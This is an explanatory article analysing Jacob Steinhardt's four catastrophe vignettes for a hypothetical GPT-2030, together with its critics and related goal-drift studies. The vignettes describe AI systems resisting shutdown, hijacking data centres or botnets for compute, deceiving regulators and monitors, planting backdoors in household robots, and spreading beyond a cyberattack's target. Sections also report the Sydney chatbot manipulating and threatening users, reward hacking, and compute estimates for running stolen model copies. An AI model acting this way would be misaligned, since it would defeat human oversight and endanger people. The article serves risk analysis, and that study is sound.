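# Jacob Steinhardt's "GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives: Four Vignettes"

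## The 2023 forecast of GPT-2030 and the idea of unwanted drives

*GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* is a blog post of 10 November 2023 in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt sketched four ways a hypothetical AI system of about 2030 could cause a catastrophe. He called the system GPT2030 and pictured it as a successor to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict text and can therefore write it. Steinhardt used "catastrophe" to mean human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, or the permanent loss of key infrastructure.

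According to the Hertz Foundation's profile, *Jacob Steinhardt*, Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, who later co-founded and now runs Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory. His November post draws on two earlier ones from his blog, Bounded Regret. *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, published on 7 June 2023, forecasts what GPT-2030 could do. *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse*, published on 31 October, explains why GPT-2030's makers might fail to control it.

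### Forecasting from the rate of progress

GPT-4 had surprised many people by June 2023, and Google's Minerva model had earlier surprised Steinhardt himself with its mathematics. He blamed these surprises on what he calls zeroth-order forecasting, in which people look at the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. This underestimates progress in a fast-moving field. In a first-order forecast, the forecaster measures how quickly some quantity has been changing, extends the trend, and then looks for reasons it might slow down or speed up.

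Minerva scored 50% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and scores on that test had risen by more than 30 points in a year. Forecasters on Metaculus expected 92% by 2025 and put the median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad at 2028. Steinhardt went further and gave even odds that, on five theorem statements drawn at random from a combinatorics journal, GPT2030 would solve more than the median member of the mathematics faculty at UC San Diego, and solve them faster. He also expected superhuman coding and hacking, since a model can keep searching a large codebase for flaws after a person would give up. He thought protein engineering was possible if developers trained the system on the right data.

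Steinhardt's central estimate was that GPT2030 would work five times as fast as a human, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. His ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so he thought the true value was as likely to fall outside them as inside, and he suspected they were still too narrow. He took human speed to be 380 words of thought a minute, close to the 370 or so that GPT-4 wrote in April 2023. The study behind the human figure found 380 words a minute when it counted the clipped phrases people think in, and about 4,200 when those phrases were expanded into full sentences. By the second count, GPT2030 would run at roughly half human speed. Steinhardt used the lower figure because it is close to the speeds at which people read and listen.

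An operator could also trade total output for speed. Spreading one copy of the model across many chips divides total output by some factor *k* but makes that copy *k*² times faster. With *k* = 5, a system at 5 times human speed would reach 125 times human speed, and total output would fall to a fifth.

### Where the 1.8 million years come from

Steinhardt's forecast estimates how much work a model could do with the amount of computation used to train it, since whoever trains a large model can afterwards run copies of it on the same hardware. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. One forward pass, the run of the network that produces a single token (a word or part of a word), takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations, so the computation used for training could produce about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 500 tokens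 a minute, so those tokens amount to about 1.8 billion minutes of human thought, or 3,400 years.

For 2030, Steinhardt assumed a training budget of 10²⁸ operations, roughly 33,000 times GPT-3's. The amount of work that much compute can produce grows far more slowly, because part of the compute goes into a bigger model, and a bigger model uses more compute per token. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, an empirical rule for splitting a training budget between model size and data, compute per token rises with the square root of the budget. The number of tokens therefore also rises with the square root, about 180-fold, which turns 3,400 years into 620,000. GPT-3 was also four times larger than the rule recommends, so a successor of the recommended size gains another factor of four and reaches 2.5 million. Steinhardt then lowered the 180 to 100, mostly because developers were running out of text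 to train on, and estimated 1.8 million years, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million.

The final step is slightly off. Multiplying 3,400 by 4 and by 100 gives 1.36 million, and reaching 1.8 million would take a factor of about 130 instead of 100. The difference hardly matters because the top of the range is 25 times the bottom.

Steinhardt wrote that copies running at five times human speed could finish the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. That is true only if the organisation's machines could repeat the entire training run in 2.4 months. Elsewhere in the post he allows for a training run of up to 1.2 years, which implies enough hardware for 1.5 million copies at human speed. On those machines the work would take 1.2 years, however fast each copy ran. Tom Davidson, who models the pace of AI progress, found a related error. The post originally had 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed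 each doing a year's work in three days, which would need more computing power than was available. By Steinhardt's own trade-off between speed and number of copies, there should be 14,400 copies, and he corrected the post.

These are also years without sleep or weekends. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that about 40 million people working ordinary hours would need 2.4 months to match the total. For comparison, Germany's labour force is around 44 million.

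Copies of one model can pool what they learn because they share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each copy sends its adjustments to a central server, which averages them and updates every copy. Steinhardt estimated that a million copies could learn in parallel at human speed. A million days is about 2,740 years, which he rounded down to 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning per day. He worried in particular about persuasion, because a system talking with a million people would gain more than a century of experience with them every hour. The 2,500-year figure measures how much experience the model would receive and is a poor guide to how much it would learn, so "human-equivalent" is generous. One reader pointed out that a person with 2,500 years to study would look for gaps in their own knowledge, while a chatbot takes whatever questions its users ask. A commenter on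 the 2024 post added that humans learn languages and mathematics from far fewer examples.

In Steinhardt's forecast, limited autonomy was the main constraint on GPT2030. His "very rough" guess was that it could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it, which at five times human speed means a check every several hours. He therefore expected the largest effects in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where a machine can easily test whether a proof is valid or an exploit works.

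The researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan found faster, cheaper copies believable but doubted that GPT-2030 would have superhuman skills. Xuan cited experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind GPT-4, learned shortcuts to multi-step problems instead of the general method. This objection is strongest against a forecast that assumes only bigger transformers. Steinhardt's compute projection seems to assume this, but his benchmark trends already reflect any better methods researchers had found.

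Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, wrote the first comment under the LessWrong copy of the post. He liked the forecast but found misalignment, the risk that a system acts against its developers' intentions despite their efforts to control it, "conspicuously absent". He asked whether GPT2030 would be a powerful adversary and, if not, why not. He also thought the autonomy estimate was unstable, because a system that could reliably work for a day across many kinds of task would soon learn to work for weeks, months and beyond.

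### Unwanted drives

Misalignment is the main subject of the October post. Steinhardt notes that engineers write ordinary software piece by piece, whereas a machine-learning system learns most of its abilities from data, and some appear unexpectedly as it grows. His central concept is the drive, a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes a system, or the world around it, towards some outcome. A chatbot has a drive to be helpful, which a competing drive to avoid harm can limit. He prefers "drive" to "goal" because something can do a lot of damage without aiming at anything, like a bull in a china shop.

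A drive is unwanted if nobody deliberately built it in and it leads to bad results. A chatbot that invents a fact shows unwanted behaviour, but this may last only a sentence. If it then insists the fact is true and tries to persuade a sceptical user, it has an unwanted drive. The difference matters because a drive persists, and may do so despite attempts to stop it.

One source of such drives is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the objective its developers wrote down but defeats the purpose they had in mind. In an experiment that Steinhardt published in 2022 with Alexander Pan and Kush Bhatia, a neural network tasked with keeping highway traffic moving fast blocked the on-ramps, which sped up the highway but made traffic worse overall. This hack required the ability to block ramps, and Steinhardt generalises that each new ability may allow a new kind of reward hacking. Where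 human raters assign the reward, the ability to fool them is one example. He had argued this in an earlier post, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, on the principle that an ability which helps a model do better in training will probably appear eventually. Two studies he cites, one of them his own with Pan and Bhatia, found that reward hacking tends to get worse as models grow.

Drives can also come from skills that a system learned for good reasons but applies in the wrong situations. Domestic cats hunt birds even when they are well fed, because hunting kept their ancestors alive. Steinhardt also gives the example of Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Sydney persistently tried to convince one user that the year was 2022, and resorted to manipulation when he disagreed. Steinhardt suggests that a useful drive against misinformation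 had combined with examples of manipulation in the training text. Sydney also threatened users who revealed its confidential instructions. This behavior may have started with an order in the instructions to keep them private, which developed into a drive to stop anyone from disclosing them.

These origins are guesses, as Steinhardt makes clear. The systematic evidence he had in 2023 covered only tendencies visible in single answers. Ethan Perez and colleagues had found in 2022 that a model with at least 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights) tended to agree with whatever views it inferred its user to hold, and gave less accurate answers to users who said they had little education. Both tendencies grew with model size. Neither is yet a drive in Steinhardt's sense, because a drive has to appear over a long stretch of behaviour, and few models at the time could behave coherently for long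 enough to study.

### From a drive without limits to the pursuit of power

Steinhardt thinks most drives should be harmless because they stop once satisfied, as thirst does after a drink. He expects something similar in models trained on varied data. A drive that took over a model's behaviour would ruin its performance on most tasks, so training would curb it. He names three exceptions.

- Some drives help almost everywhere, so training has no reason to curb them. Building a better picture of the world is one, and persuading people that the system is useful and well-meaning is another.
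- Fine-tuning, a later round of training on narrower material, can strip the limit from a drive that is consistently useful on that material.
- A drive may switch on only rarely in training and help every time it does. A drive against spreading harmful information could improve a model's refusals during training and then, after release, lead it to threaten users.

Steinhardt expected future systems to have some unwanted drives unless developers took countermeasures, and he thought a single drive could come to dominate if it kept reinforcing itself.

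A system's drives can lead it to seek power because some things help with almost any aim, such as resources, self-improvement and continued operation. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described these in 2008, and the field now calls them convergent instrumental subgoals. A system built to maximise a company's profit could do better by sabotaging competitors or lobbying for favourable laws. If instructed to obey the law, it would search for ways around it. More laboratories and computers would help even with a harmless-sounding aim like discovering new facts about physics. Steinhardt concludes that a very capable system with any sufficiently expansive drive will tend to seek power.

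Steinhardt introduced the term "drive" to cover behaviour without a goal, but a drive of that kind would not lead a system to pursue intermediate goals, because only a system that picks actions for their consequences has a reason to do so. The November scenarios assume this ability, since they concern "GPT2030++", a version of GPT-2030 with human-level planning added.

The step is disputed even for planners. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its leading defences fail. He separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power would help many kinds of agent reach their goals, that many kinds of agent would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The usual reasoning supports the first claim, but an argument for existential risk requires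 the third. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

Thorstad is partly criticising a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It holds that for "most" ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, the best policy keeps options open. Suppose, for example, that shutting down leads to one lasting outcome and staying on leaves a choice of two. Three different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and staying on is best in four. Thorstad objects that the theorem counts possible reward assignments but doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce. He also argues that the single shutdown state could be replaced with a large network of harmless states, such as ones in which the machine counts sheep. By the same theorem, going there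 would then be best under most reward assignments, so either the danger is easy to fix or the counting proves little.

Steinhardt's posts do not rely on the theorem, so its failure would not weaken his argument. Thorstad's bank robber example is a more serious problem for him because it raises the question of why a system's other drives would not restrain the dangerous one. Steinhardt tries to answer this with his three exceptions. They are plausible mechanisms, but in 2023 he could not point to a system in which one of them had produced an unlimited drive. However, his scenarios need only one powerful system to go wrong, whatever the majority do, which is a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks.

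The two also disagree about where the trend leads. Thorstad expects broader training and better moral understanding to make bad generalisation rarer. He reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, refused outright when he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. This is thin evidence against a drive, because Steinhardt's concern is what a system does over a long run of actions, which a good answer to one chat question does not test. The studies of reward hacking are evidence against Thorstad's expectation, though they too come from systems much simpler than the one in dispute.

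### Why misuse makes misalignment worse

Steinhardt uses "misuse" to mean people deliberately turning AI to harmful ends, such as mass surveillance, cyberattacks or new pathogens. He admits that misuse is not his area of expertise. He is interested in how it affects the unwanted drives.

Companies usually finish training a chatbot by rewarding answers that human raters like, but someone preparing a cyberattack would reward quite different behaviour. Steinhardt imagines an AI system trained to carry out an attack like North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony. The training could give the system general drives to infect new machines and copy itself, and these might not stop at the intended victim. The attacker would want most of this dangerous behaviour but would be unable to contain it. People who misuse AI are also likely to take fewer precautions than ordinary developers.

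Steinhardt cites how much worse Sydney behaved than GPT-4 as evidence that carelessness matters. The comparison supports his point about precautions but has no bearing on malice, because Sydney was a commercial product from a large company. His remaining argument depends on his optimistic view that it was likely, though not certain, that researchers could deal with emergent drives if they worked hard at it. In that case, more of the danger comes from people who don't make the effort.

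## The four scenarios, step by step

*GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* applies these ideas to four invented cases that play out over weeks to years. One involves misalignment, one involves pure misuse, and the other two, about business competition and a cyberattack, combine both. Steinhardt wanted each story to make extinction or another permanent catastrophe plausible. He did not expect any of them to happen as written, because they are too specific. He was already worried about powerful systems that nobody could reliably control, but concrete examples helped him work out what he believed.

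### What the system can do

All four scenarios assume that the world has a system at least as capable as GPT2030++. Steinhardt gives it seven abilities:

- superhuman programming and hacking
- superhuman persuasion
- superhuman "conceptual" protein design, which means that it can produce good hypotheses and help to design experiments but cannot physically run them
- copying itself, if it has the computers to run the copies
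- passing on what one copy learns to all the others
- thinking five times as fast as a human
- human-level planning, decision-making and modelling of the world

Only the last of these goes beyond the June forecast. Steinhardt thought it a fair addition because he was assuming "merely" human-level performance, but the scenarios depend on it heavily. The second scenario needs a system that can carry out a business plan over months or years, whereas the GPT2030 of the June forecast could work alone for only a few days.

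In November, Steinhardt also assumes superhuman abilities in protein engineering and persuasion, which he had treated only as possibilities in June.

The extra ability also makes the expected date later. When Steinhardt wrote the scenarios, his median estimate for when a system as capable as GPT2030++ would arrive was 2035, with some uncertainty about how fast it would run. The year in the name comes from the June forecast, which described a weaker system.

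### Scenario 1: a search for physics facts that does not stop

In the first scenario, developers train a model to query outside sources, or gather information in other ways, whenever this helps with a task. As a precaution, they train it to do so only when a request calls for it. The model ends up with a drive to acquire new information that the right request can switch on, and the precaution doesn't limit how long the resulting search can last.

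A curious user then asks the model for all the information it can find about physics. The model stops after five or ten facts. The user eventually gets it to continue in a loop and leaves it running for several weeks.

A language model chooses each new token based on the text so far, including its own earlier output. After weeks in the loop, that text is mostly a record of the model gathering information. Steinhardt supposes that the model continues the pattern so strongly that the drive overrides its safety training. To speed up its search with more computing power, the model starts breaking into machines with GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The largest data centres have strong security, but it can run thousands of copies of itself in smaller ones or on a botnet of hijacked computers. It also breaks into surveillance cameras and messaging servers for more information.

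The model eventually concludes that people will discover what it is doing and shut it down, which would end the search. To prevent this, it disrupts power grids, communication networks and defence systems. It can prepare these attacks quickly because 2,600 copies working at human speed can do 2,600 weeks, or 50 years, of thinking in one week, provided they can look for different security flaws in parallel.

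One reader asked why GPT2030++ would think only five times as fast as a human when the June post had allowed for much more. The reply was that a further fourfold speedup would leave an eighth as many copies, a poor trade-off for a system with only a couple of thousand. The faster set-up might also need a special network between machines, which hijacked computers would lack.

By now the system can watch its opponents and react to their plans faster than they can make them. It can also win allies and sow division through personal conversations and fake media. Steinhardt adds that it might use drones to assassinate world leaders if it could control physical machines. Every day it survives, it gains more computers and more practice with physical devices. Steinhardt does not say who wins. He thinks humanity is resilient, but that its victory "doesn't feel like a safe bet".

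Steinhardt could have told a simpler story in which the model hacks its own data centre and gets millions of copies instead of thousands. He decided against it because central servers have many safeguards that the model would struggle to get past unnoticed.

#### Could one user change the model?

In this scenario, the drive grows out of the model's own past outputs, which exist only in the one long run. Steinhardt does not spell this out, but the most natural reading of his explanation is that the weights do not have to change, so other users still get the model they had before. A reader of the post objected that one user should not be able to give the whole model new drives, since the effect would average out over its conversations with hundreds of millions of other people. This worry is natural after the June forecast, in which a central server averages what all the copies learn, but that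 averaging would not affect a drive that depends on the outputs of a single run.

Later in the story, a fresh copy of the model would have the same weights but no record of the weeks spent collecting physics facts, so it should behave normally. For the copies to act like the original, the original run would have to pass its record on to each of them or retrain them, and Steinhardt mentions neither.

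The same reader argued that if one user can set this off, a service with a hundred million users should have ten thousand such cases at once. Nothing in Steinhardt's mechanism rules this out. More cases would make it more likely that one becomes dangerous, but they would probably also give developers some warning, because weaker models should make clumsy attempts first. The scenario is therefore most plausible if an early case succeeds or developers ignore the warnings.

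#### From a habit to a new plan

Another objection is that continuing a pattern explains why the model keeps making queries but not why it moves from collecting facts to hacking, since weeks of physics queries contain no examples of breaking into computers. The commenter thought the model would have to reason against the pattern or find a smooth path from its old ways of gathering information to the new one, and asked what kind of architecture could do this.

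Part of an answer follows from what Steinhardt wrote in October about instrumental subgoals. A good planner that wanted physics facts would have a reason to want more computers. On this view, the long run of queries determines what the system pursues, and the system uses its planning ability to find the means. This is an inference from the two posts, and it assumes that repetition strengthens an aim. Repetition might instead strengthen a routine, in which case a model that had made ten thousand queries would just keep making them.

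Later experiments give more support to the routine. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. They gave each model the lasting goal of low carbon emissions but told it to pursue profit first as a temporary step. Most of the models then had trouble switching back, especially after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, drifted substantially after 16 rounds, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed almost entirely on course even after 64. The researchers did not retrain the models, so the drift came from the text in front of them, as in Steinhardt's scenario.

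To find the cause, the team replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, and nearly all of the drift scores fell substantially. In another test, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. The more of these a model had in its context, the more it drifted. Drift therefore seems to depend more on the model imitating its own record than on the length of the text, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The models drifted mainly when the task required them to change their behaviour, and they were worse at selling their old shares than at choosing new ones. This looks like inertia, with no sign that a strong habit makes a model more inventive.

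Newer models resist goal drift better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of simulation with models such as GPT-5.1 and sent them news and messages that pushed against their goal. All except GPT-4o mini kept to their goal. But many drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

The team also ran a test closer to Steinhardt's scenario, because each model had to go against its own earlier actions. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote its instructions to require low emissions. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers also did well.

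These experiments set one instruction against another, whereas Steinhardt's scenario requires a long run to override safety training. There is some evidence for this too. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" over a long conversation. Models also forget instructions during ordinary work. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 violated safety constraints from many turns earlier at a rate of 11.5%. A long run can evidently weaken a model's limits, but the scenario also requires the model to form a plan to seize computers. That is a much larger step, and none of these studies found a model taking it.

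### Scenario 2: ruthless firms and household robots

The second scenario takes months to years. AI systems earn their owners a lot of money, either by selling useful skills or by doing research that leads to new products. Many firms train such systems and begin to let them make business decisions, because the systems can take in more data than people and understand the whole market better.

The firms train their systems to obey the law and avoid harm, and firms that don't face penalties. But every firm gains by going as close to these limits as it can. Steinhardt imagines a dial for how "cutthroat" a system's decisions are, which successful owners turn up as far as they can without creating obvious problems.

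Training under these conditions gives the systems several drives. Owners want their systems to earn money and weaken competitors, so they reward both directly. The systems also acquire a drive to find creative ways around rules, because this helps them avoid regulation. A drive to persuade people of their good intentions also helps with regulators, and it makes the company more likely to follow the systems' advice. The systems can test their messages on millions of users at once, and they become so persuasive that owners and the public often believe a ruthless decision is for the greater good, which makes problems harder to notice.

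Eventually one company turns the dial too far, and its system forms a plan to eliminate all competitors. It starts ventures in robotics, miniaturisation, chemical engineering and manufacturing, all of which make business sense. Together they cut the cost of autonomous robots by many orders of magnitude, and most homes get small robots. The system has secretly built in a backdoor for taking control of the robots and a mechanism for making a deadly toxin. Human monitors miss the mechanism because the system understands the chemistry better than they do.

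The system waits until people have bought hundreds of millions of the robots, which outnumber the American and Chinese militaries by more than ten to one. It uses the robots to destroy competing firms and to stop anyone from acting against it. By this stage it treats anyone who resists as a competitor. The system takes over most of the world's resources and uses them to earn more money.

The early steps require no unusual behaviour from anyone. Each owner wants a slightly more aggressive system than its competitors have, and nobody wants a takeover. Keeping the plan secret is the difficult part. Steinhardt argues that backdoors are generally hard to detect because the designer has much more freedom than the person looking for them. That is a good reason to doubt that human inspectors would find one, but in this scenario the rival firms also have advanced AI systems, and every reason to take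 apart a competitor's best-selling robot. The plan therefore seems to need a system well ahead of its rivals, which is not one of the seven assumptions.

It is also unclear why the trouble would start with a plan for mass killing. If owners turn the dial up gradually, bribery and sabotage would probably come first, and these might provoke a crackdown. Steinhardt would have to answer that the systems are persuasive enough to explain such incidents away. They would have to keep persuading regulators and the public for years, so persuasion matters almost as much in this scenario as the robots do.

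### Scenario 3: a cyberattack that outgrows its target

The third scenario develops the Sony-style attack from the October post. A government uses a language model against a large but clearly defined target. The model runs copies of itself on the computers it has broken into, and the copies search for more targets. Some of the computers are much more powerful than others, so the attackers train the model to make smaller versions of itself that fit each machine. It does this by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one.

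The main objectives in this training are to acquire computing power and to make copies, and the model develops a drive for each. The attackers want both drives, within limits, and include measures to keep the attack on its target. But distillation corrupts these measures, and some copies start to spread indiscriminately.

Copies that lose their limits soon outnumber the rest, because a copy that keeps its limits stops when it runs out of permitted targets. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack covers 10,000 machines and that one copy in a thousand loses its limits. The other 9,990 stop at the edge of the target. If the ten faulty copies can keep doubling their number, they will pass one billion after 27 doublings. A rare mistake is therefore enough to spread the attack far beyond its target, even if the system has no plan to take over the world and no hostility towards people.

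In Steinhardt's scenario, this "strain" infects a large share of the world's computers and smartphones and brings down the digital infrastructure. It keeps finding new ways to break in, so it takes over replacement devices even when their makers have fixed every flaw it used before. People permanently lose access to digital devices. He does not say how long any of this would take.

He also does not explain why distillation would remove the limits but leave the hacking skills intact. One possible reason is that a small model learns best what its training examples show most often. Examples from a cyberattack would include many successful break-ins but would rarely show the model leaving a machine alone because it was outside the target. Even so, a copy small enough for a phone might be able to repeat known attacks but not invent new ones. Larger copies on better machines would then have to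 do that.

A long outage would be a disaster, but it would meet Steinhardt's definition of a catastrophe only if it was permanent. The scenario therefore depends mostly on the claim that every attempt to rebuild would fail. The virus would have to beat each new generation of devices, because the defenders could recover by keeping a single network clean and expanding it. They might also have advanced AI, and Steinhardt had listed better cyberdefence among its benefits in October. The virus also runs on the infrastructure it is wrecking, so it would have trouble reaching new devices if it brought down too many networks.

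### Scenario 4: a stolen biology model

In the fourth scenario, terrorists use a model that does what they ask, so no unwanted drive is involved, despite the post's title. Steinhardt starts from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, which he thought already understood some aspects of proteins at a superhuman level. He imagines an "AlphaFold 5" that understands biological engineering much more broadly. If its developers also trained it on language, it could connect this knowledge to the scientific literature and make new discoveries.

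A terrorist group steals a copy of the model and recruits a few people with doctorates in biology to make a virus deadlier than any found in nature. The work takes two years because the group is small, has to stay hidden, and needs strict precautions against an accidental release, and because published procedures often fail in a new laboratory. When the researchers get stuck, the model helps them quickly find what went wrong. Once the group has the virus, it threatens to release it.

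Steinhardt considered a more dramatic version, in which a sufficiently intelligent system designs a bioweapon by thought alone or gives people simple instructions. He rejected it because the laboratories that can design new organisms took many years to build and rely on equipment and on practical knowledge that nobody has fully written down. This is also why the protein-design ability on his list is only "conceptual". His scenario depends on whether a few people working in secret could do the physical work, and he admits that they might fail or infect themselves, even with a very capable system.

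The scale of the harm is uncertain too. COVID-19 infected most of the world's population, so Steinhardt reasons that a deadlier, faster-spreading and harder-to-control virus could kill a significant fraction of humanity. He argues that if even 20% of people died in a short time, about 1.6 billion today, society could destabilise and start a chain of effects that would be hard to recover from. Because this would fall short of extinction, it would count as a catastrophe in his sense only if the collapse that followed did permanent damage, and he does not describe how that would happen.

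## How plausible Steinhardt, his experts and his readers found the scenarios

For each scenario, Steinhardt gave a probability of between 3% and 20% that "something like it" would be possible once a system as capable as GPT2030++ exists. For the scenario to happen, such a system would also have to attempt it and succeed.

Suppose a scenario has a 10% chance of being possible. If it is possible, there is a 50% chance that a system attempts it and a 50% chance that the attempt works. The chance that it happens is then 2.5%. Steinhardt's figures are therefore upper limits on the risk, although the risk comes closer to those limits if many systems have many years to try.

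Steinhardt doesn't say where in the range each scenario falls or give a combined probability. If the four scenarios were independent, the chance that at least one is possible would be 11% with each at 3%, and 59% with each at 20%. The true figure should be lower because the scenarios overlap. For example, two of them need a system that can break into huge numbers of computers.

Steinhardt found the scenarios about business competition and the cyberattack most plausible, followed by the search for physics facts and then the stolen biology model. He thought this ranking supported his view that misuse makes misalignment worse, since the top two scenarios involve both. Of the other two, one involves only misalignment and the other only misuse, so he concluded that solving only one problem would probably not be enough.

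Four invented stories are weak evidence for a general rule, and one of the top two, the competition scenario, fits the rule only if "misuse" is defined broadly, because the firms in it are trying to make money. In his October post, Steinhardt had counted developers who maximise profit among his examples of misuse, but someone who considers this ordinary business would see only one mixed scenario in the top two. He also gave a better argument in that post, which is that extreme outcomes often come from several risk factors acting together.

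### What the experts thought

Steinhardt discussed the biology scenario with two experts, who thought it might be possible but leaned towards it being infeasible as written. Drug designers usually have to test their work on people and revise it, and a terrorist group could not do this with a virus. Even a very strong conceptual understanding of biology might not make up for the lack of testing.

The biologists thought other, more feasible routes could lead to a virus that kills 1–10% of the world's population, or roughly 80 to 800 million people. Steinhardt left out the details to avoid giving anyone ideas, so readers cannot check the biologists' judgement. Deaths on that scale would not by themselves meet his definition of a catastrophe.

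For the two hacking scenarios, he consulted a computer security researcher and a couple of systems engineers. The security researcher was very unsure how large a botnet could get. The Slammer worm once infected a large number of machines very quickly, but security has generally improved since. It may now be impossible to infect a large share of the world's computers, or a strong enough attack might still do so.

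The systems engineers thought it would be very difficult to run a large model on hijacked consumer machines, which they expected to be about 1,000 times less efficient than specialised chips such as Nvidia's A100. One of them added that the model might need a second or more for each token. Steinhardt estimates that a person processes four to eight tokens a second, so at that speed the model would think several times slower than a human. This is a serious problem for the physics scenario, in which the model thinks five times faster than a human and reacts to plans faster than people can make them. The engineers found it more plausible that a model would break into data centres, especially if many smaller ones have large numbers of GPUs in future.

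Hacking and bioweapons were both harder than Steinhardt had expected, which moderately lowered his probability of a catastrophe, though he gives no figures for before and after. He also does not report consulting experts on the competition scenario, which he ranks joint first. It may rank so high partly because no expert looked for its practical obstacles.

### Data centres and botnets

In an appendix, Steinhardt estimated whether a hacker could get enough computing power for the physics scenario. He thought GPT-4 used about 10¹² operations per forward pass and assumed an upper limit of 10¹⁴ for GPT2030++. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model 100 times larger needs 10,000 times as much computation to train, which would cost $1 trillion at the prices OpenAI paid for GPT-4. His June forecast implies a median of 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, about a sixth of the upper limit.

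If a human thinks at four tokens a second, one copy of the model at human speed needs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A hacker with 10¹⁸ operations per second could then run 2,500 copies.

The figure of four tokens a second does not match the June post Steinhardt cites for it, where he estimated human thought at 500 tokens a minute, or about eight a second. Four a second is closer to the speed at which people talk. Correcting the figure cuts the number of copies to 1,200 and the thinking they do each week from 50 years to 23. The sixfold margin in the compute needed for a forward pass matters more. With the June figures for both, the same hardware would run 7,500 copies.

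Data centres could easily supply this much computing power. An H100, one of Nvidia's best chips in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a hacker would need about 1,000 of them. Steinhardt left out Google, Amazon and Microsoft because of their heavy security and looked at smaller companies. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, had at least 3,500 H100s, and 30% of those would have been enough. The AI company Inflection planned a data centre with 22,000, of which a hacker would need 5%. The figure of 10¹⁵ is a peak speed that real programs rarely reach, but a hacker could compensate by taking over a few thousand chips.

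Botnets are a much harder route. Most consumer machines are too small to hold one copy of the model, so many would have to work together over slow connections. Steinhardt therefore accepted a 1,000-fold loss, which raises the requirement from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations per second. He estimated the world's computing power in 2023 at about 10²², so the botnet would need about a tenth of it, although he expected the total to grow a lot.

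The table shows how many copies different collections of hardware could run at four tokens a second. The 1,000-fold loss applies to every row except the first.

| Hardware | Operations per second | Copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of CoreWeave's H100s in 2023 | 10¹⁸ | 2,500 |
| Smominru, a botnet that mined cryptocurrency | 3 × 10¹⁶ | fewer than 1 |
| Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, at its peak | 10¹⁸ | 2 or 3 |
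| A possible botnet of 10 million machines in 2030 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 225 |
| The botnet that the scenario requires | 10²¹ | 2,500 |

For the 2030 botnet, Steinhardt assumed that 30% of the machines would have a chip capable of 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, and that the hacker could use all of that capacity. For past botnets, he had assumed the malware used only 10% of each machine's resources. Applying the same 10% limit to the 2030 botnet would cut the 225 copies to about 22 and leave the botnet more than 100 times too small, instead of 11 times.

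He thought a very capable hacker might close the gap by building a larger botnet than any so far, by running smaller distilled copies, or through future efficiency gains. He still considered the botnet less likely than the data centres. Distillation seems the most promising of the three options, because a copy that fits on one machine avoids most of the 1,000-fold loss. The cyberattack scenario already relies on such copies, so the engineers' objection weakens it less than it weakens the physics scenario.

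The shortage of hardware also explains the limit of five times human speed, which one reader had questioned. Hardware that could run 2,500 copies at human speed would run 500 at five times human speed. A further fourfold speedup would leave only about 60 copies and halve the total output.

### What readers made of them

The vignettes received 50 points and 5 comments on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk. The June forecast received 185 points and 43 comments, according to Steinhardt's list of posts there. The forum's moderators had also curated the forecast, which probably brought it more readers. *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* is listed in an online bibliography, but few if any later papers or courses seem to have used it.

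One commenter found it very implausible that a single agent could threaten the world, because even an exceptionally intelligent person has trouble getting far ahead of everyone else alone. An AI system would also have to gather data from the world, and people would be more likely to notice as the data gathering grew. Making copies would add to the problem, because the original would have to stop them from going rogue and attracting attention. The commenter thought it likelier that people would willingly give AI agents more and more economic power over several years. The agents would then use that power together to gain political power by the same means humans use.

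The comparison with a lone genius is weak, since Steinhardt imagines thousands of copies that share what they learn. The point about rogue copies is stronger, but it isn't reassuring, because rogue copies cause the disaster in the cyberattack scenario. The commenter's alternative resembles the early part of the competition scenario without the secret plan or the robots. It is more plausible because it needs fewer unlikely steps, but it would be a catastrophe in Steinhardt's sense only if people could never take the power back.

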